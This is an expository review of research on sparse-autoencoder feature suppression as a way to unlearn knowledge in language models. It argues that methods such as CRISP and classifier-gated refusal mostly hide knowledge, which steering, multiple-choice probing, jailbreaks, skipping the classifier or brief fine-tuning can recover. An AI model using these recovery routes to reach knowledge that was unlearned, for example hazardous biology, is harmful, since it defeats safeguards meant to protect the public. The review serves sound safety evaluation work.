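Language makes a good test case because a model can understand French without writing it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) suppressed latents that respond to a single language in Google's Gemma 3 models, then tested the models' ability to produce, comprehend and translate that language, and their general reasoning on MMLU. Ablating one French latent suppressed French production but left French comprehension and MMLU performance intact. The study concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its underlying knowledge.

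*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) had already shown that these latents can strongly influence output. Changing one latent at one layer of two smaller Gemma models switched the output language to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, with up to 90% success.

A test that measures only production can make this kind of control look like a lost ability. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed the top two latents for a language and found that the model's next-word prediction error rose much more on text in that language than on other text. The paper concludes that removing the latents can cause a loss of "only specific language capabilities". A model that understood French perfectly but was strongly biased toward continuing in English would also predict French text badly. Translation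 from French into English would test comprehension better, since it requires understanding French but not writing it.

French may be an unusually favourable example for the claim that feature suppression is shallow. A multilingual model has to choose the language of its reply separately from the content, so it would naturally have a latent that controls only that choice. A latent for a virus might be more involved in recalling facts about it. The study raises the question of whether fine-tuning and other interventions work in the same shallow way, but its experiment on French doesn't answer it.

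A different kind of unlearning provides some evidence about facts. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the TOFU biographies into five languages and made models forget them. Unlearning acted mainly in the later layers and left the early layers' shared representation of the languages largely intact. Adding a single steering direction while the model ran recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. As with RMU's added vector, a single direction can't hold the answers, so most of the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned model itself.

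### CRISP writes the suppression into the weights

An intervention that acts only while the model runs doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can leave it out. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the model to keep the chosen latents' activations low without the intervention.

They first run a target set and a retain set through the model and an existing dictionary. For each latent, they count the tokens on which it fires in each set and keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference. From these they select the latents whose total activation on the target set is at least three times that on the retain set. The training loss for unlearning is

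$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{target}}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\in\text{selected}}\big[f_i(t)+\lambda\,c_t\big],$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the latent's activation on token $t$ and $c_t$ is the average activation of the whole dictionary on that token. Two further terms keep the model's activations close to their original values on the retain set and on 20 harmless sentences about the subject.

Ashuach and colleagues make only a small change to the weights. They use LoRA, which adds to each weight matrix a correction with only a few independent directions. Their best settings used 4 or 8 directions, in layers 3 to 9. As with RMU, anything the other layers store remains in the weights.

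They tested CRISP on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They tried 200 settings for each method and chose the best one using separate validation questions. The harmless questions in the table are biology or computer science questions from MMLU.

| Model and subject | Hazardous questions: original, RMU, CRISP | Harmless questions: original, RMU, CRISP |
|---|---|---|
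| Llama, biology | 68.3%, 34.5%, 30.9% | 76.8%, 67.8%, 74.1% |
| Gemma, biology | 55.3%, 27.8%, 29.7% | 55.3%, 48.8%, 54.5% |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 41.0%, 33.7%, 29.4% | 54.0%, 55.0%, 53.0% |
| Gemma, cybersecurity | 33.9%, 28.7%, 27.3% | 39.0%, 36.0%, 38.0% |

CRISP usually brings accuracy closer than RMU does to the 25% expected from guessing, and in biology it does much less damage to harmless knowledge. Its text is also more fluent. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the Llama model unlearned with CRISP the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", it continued with readable sentences about viral proteins and the host cell's metabolism, while the RMU model broke down into repeated words.

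That continuation also shows that the model can still recognise and discuss viruses. The latents that CRISP suppressed in Llama respond to broad topics such as viral infections in mammals, the spread of disease, and mosquitoes. They may have been active on this harmless prompt, since CRISP learns to suppress them only in the target context, or the model may not have needed them to write the continuation. Either way, their inactivity on the target set would not show that the facts are missing from the model.

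Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge returns. They promise "permanent removal rather than inference-time control" on the *CRISP* project page, but in the paper's limitations section they concede that residual information may persist and leave resistance to adversarial extraction for future work.

### An outside test of CRISP

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) ran part of the missing test in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They applied CRISP to 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, in chat versions of the same two models. They asked each question both with four answer options and without any.

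After CRISP, Gemma chose the right option for 32.9% of the questions but produced the right answer for only 2.1% when they were asked as open questions. Llama scored 36.9% and 4.8%. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, Gemma recognised about 11% of the answers and Llama about 16%, three to five times as many as they produced. Some of this gap would exist in any model, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Still, if the models had been tested only on open questions, the forgetting would have seemed almost complete.

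The low scores on open questions after CRISP also partly reflect a wider failure to answer, rather than precise forgetting of the concept. After CRISP, the Gemma model correctly answered only 41.9% of open questions about neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels when the concept was Harry Potter. When Suslik and colleagues changed only the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the model's input, it correctly answered more than 77%.

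Suslik and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few paragraphs about each concept. They tested the earlier methods CRISP, RMU and PISCES (which edits weights through dictionary features without fine-tuning), and report that accuracy on Llama returned to between 70% and 76%. The paragraphs may have taught the models some of the answers. But a model unlearned with the paper's own method, which removes concept features from the embeddings as well as the later layers, reached only 35% after retraining, so the paragraphs alone evidently weren't enough to raise every model to 70%. The earlier methods probably left something in the model that made relearning easier, although removing parts of the embeddings could also have made it harder to learn anything about the concept.

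Most feature comparisons also leave out the embeddings. A dictionary for a middle layer describes what the model has computed by that layer, so it doesn't directly show what the embeddings store. Adding the embedding edit to RMU and CRISP lowered accuracy after relearning by 31–33% on Llama and 16–24% on Gemma, which suggests that some of the recoverable information was in the embeddings.

### Random directions in LLaDA

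When a method suppresses a subject's latents and accuracy falls, the choice of latents may not be the reason. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by also suppressing random directions. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps.

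At each of three layers, they took the 64 latents whose average squared activation on cybersecurity text most exceeded that on ordinary text. The decoder vectors of these latents span a 64-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional activation space. With $Q_\ell$ for a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning it at layer $\ell$, Seo and Kim trained the model with the loss

$$L=\lambda\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h_\ell Q_\ell\big\|^2+L_{\text{retain}}+10\,L_{\text{MCQ}}.$$

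The first term shrinks the part of the activations that lies in the chosen directions. On MMLU questions, the last term keeps the model's relative preferences among the four answer letters close to the original model's.

Seo and Kim repeated the training with 64 latents drawn at random from the same dictionary, and with 64 *Gaussian* directions drawn at random from the whole activation space. The table shows the results at $\lambda=0.2$. They counted empty answers on 100 cybersecurity questions that required a written reply.

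| Suppressed directions | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03% | 64.61% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 32.36% | 62.19% | 90% |
| Random latents | 30.23% | 61.69% | not given |
| Selected latents | 26.82% | 60.34% | 91% |

Suppressing random latents produced about four-fifths of the drop in cybersecurity accuracy, and suppressing Gaussian directions produced about two-thirds. A model trained on only the two retention terms kept its original scores, so the suppression caused the drop. Arbitrary directions probably work so well because the penalty applies only to cybersecurity text, so training disrupts the model's processing of that text whatever the directions represent. RMU's random vector is similar in this respect.

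Selecting latents had some effect of its own, a 5.5-point difference in cybersecurity accuracy from the Gaussian directions (95% interval, 3.1 to 7.9 points). But suppressing the selected latents also reduced general knowledge more. Between two runs with almost equal MMLU scores (62.7%), the difference in cybersecurity accuracy was 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Seo and Kim chose this pair after seeing the test results. In another experiment, with weaker suppression and three training seeds, the Gaussian directions did as well as the selected latents.

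The empty answers make the accuracy figures even harder to interpret. On the same 100 questions, the model with suppressed latents chose the right letter 27 times, but in 24 of those cases it wrote nothing when it had to generate an answer. The multiple-choice test compares only the four letters, and their median combined probability had fallen from 97.97% to 0.22%. The retention loss may have allowed this, since it preserves the letters' relative probabilities but not their total. An accuracy near 25% could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it can no longer answer questions in this form.

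Another of Seo and Kim's experiments shows that the measure an unlearning method targets can overstate how much the model has lost. They trained a new dictionary at one layer and suppressed 64 of its latents. On separate cybersecurity documents, the squared length of the activations in the chosen directions fell 86%, from 473.1 to 64.8. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 43.0% to 38.2%, about a quarter of the way to guessing, so the model could still choose most of the answers it had known.

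Suppressing a latent's direction can also disturb text on which the latent is inactive. Suppose cybersecurity text has an activation of 1 along some direction and ordinary text has $-2$. The latent's activation is 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so it looks specific to cybersecurity. But the penalty depends on squared length, which is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so removing the direction would disturb ordinary text more. Seo and Kim found that, at the early and middle stages of generation in LLaDA, the selected latents were more active on cybersecurity text even though their directions carried more of the activation on ordinary text.

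Random controls can also support a method. Suslik and colleagues compared their edit of Llama's embeddings with two cruder edits of the same tokens, and the choice of features clearly mattered. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept was 45.8% after their edit, 69.6% when they replaced the embeddings with an average, and 76.9% when they added noise.

### A dictionary that the training never used

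Training a new dictionary on the unlearned model would restore some of the value of a feature comparison, because the unlearning could not have optimised against that dictionary. If the new dictionary contained a latent that responds to the forgotten subject, the old latent's inactivity would have been misleading evidence of erasure. A crosscoder trained on both models could serve the same purpose, though its sparsity penalty can create artefacts. Neither Ashuach and colleagues nor Seo and Kim ran this control. Seo and Kim used their new dictionary to choose what to suppress, not to examine the model afterwards.

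An easier alternative is to suppress half of the latents for a subject and monitor the other half. The unsuppressed latents would be a better test than the suppressed ones, though not a fully independent one, since related latents overlap. CRISP would also affect them directly, because its $\lambda c_t$ term penalises the average activation of the entire dictionary.

If the new dictionary has no latent for the subject, that could be an accident of its training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that dictionaries with similar functional behaviour don't necessarily contain the same features. Researchers would therefore have to train several dictionaries, say five, on each model. Finding the latent in all five for the original model and in none for the unlearned one would be much stronger evidence of a change than one missing latent. For diffusion models, the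 comparison would also have to cover several stages of generation, because Seo and Kim found that latents selected at an early stage overlapped much less with those selected at a late stage than two selections from the same stage overlapped with each other.

Some of the activation lies outside any dictionary. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that no manipulation of latents can reach the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and measures how much the dictionary captures by

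$$1-\frac{\|\hat h-h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

Suppression may push information into the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, which the comparison doesn't cover. To check for this, divide the length of the reconstruction error by the length of the activation and subtract the result from 1. If the activation has length 10 and the reconstruction misses it by 3, the score is 0.7. A clear fall in this score on forget-set text, but not on other text, would be a warning that information had moved into the missing part.

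### When suppression may be enough

People who build these methods can reply that they need to control what the model does, not prove that it has forgotten anything. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes this position openly and describes unlearning as access control. Its system, ARIA, leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier reads dictionary latents as the model writes, and if it detects the subject to be forgotten, the system answers "I don't know." *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also uses a classifier to decide when to intervene, and argues that earlier dictionary-based methods did badly because their interventions were imprecise.

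Under ARIA, if the classifier misses a fraction $\epsilon$ of the forget-set states and the fixed reply reveals nothing, the average leakage is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest possible leakage. This guarantee covers prompts like those in the forget set, but an attacker will look for prompts that the classifier misses. Li, Duan and colleagues report that three kinds of attack changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1%. This robustness is useful to a company that hosts the model, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifier.

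Writing the suppression into the weights removes that option. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses latents for the forgotten subject to decide which weight changes to allow, and latents unrelated to it to choose where to push the activations. Under four kinds of jailbreak, including role play and disguised wording, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the hazardous questions was 13.59% lower with this method than with run-time steering, and 2.83% lower than with RMU. This is good evidence that the method makes the knowledge harder to reach by prompting, which may be enough for a model behind a filtered service.

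If a model's weights are released, suppression also needs to withstand further training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that suppression of a memorised secret survived fine-tuning on background text without the secret. That would keep users from accidentally restoring the secret when they fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes, although Doshi and Stickland found that unrelated training could undo several unlearning methods. Training on the secret itself restored it within one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same threshold, so the edits provided almost no resistance. A probe could also still read the secret perfectly from the edited model.
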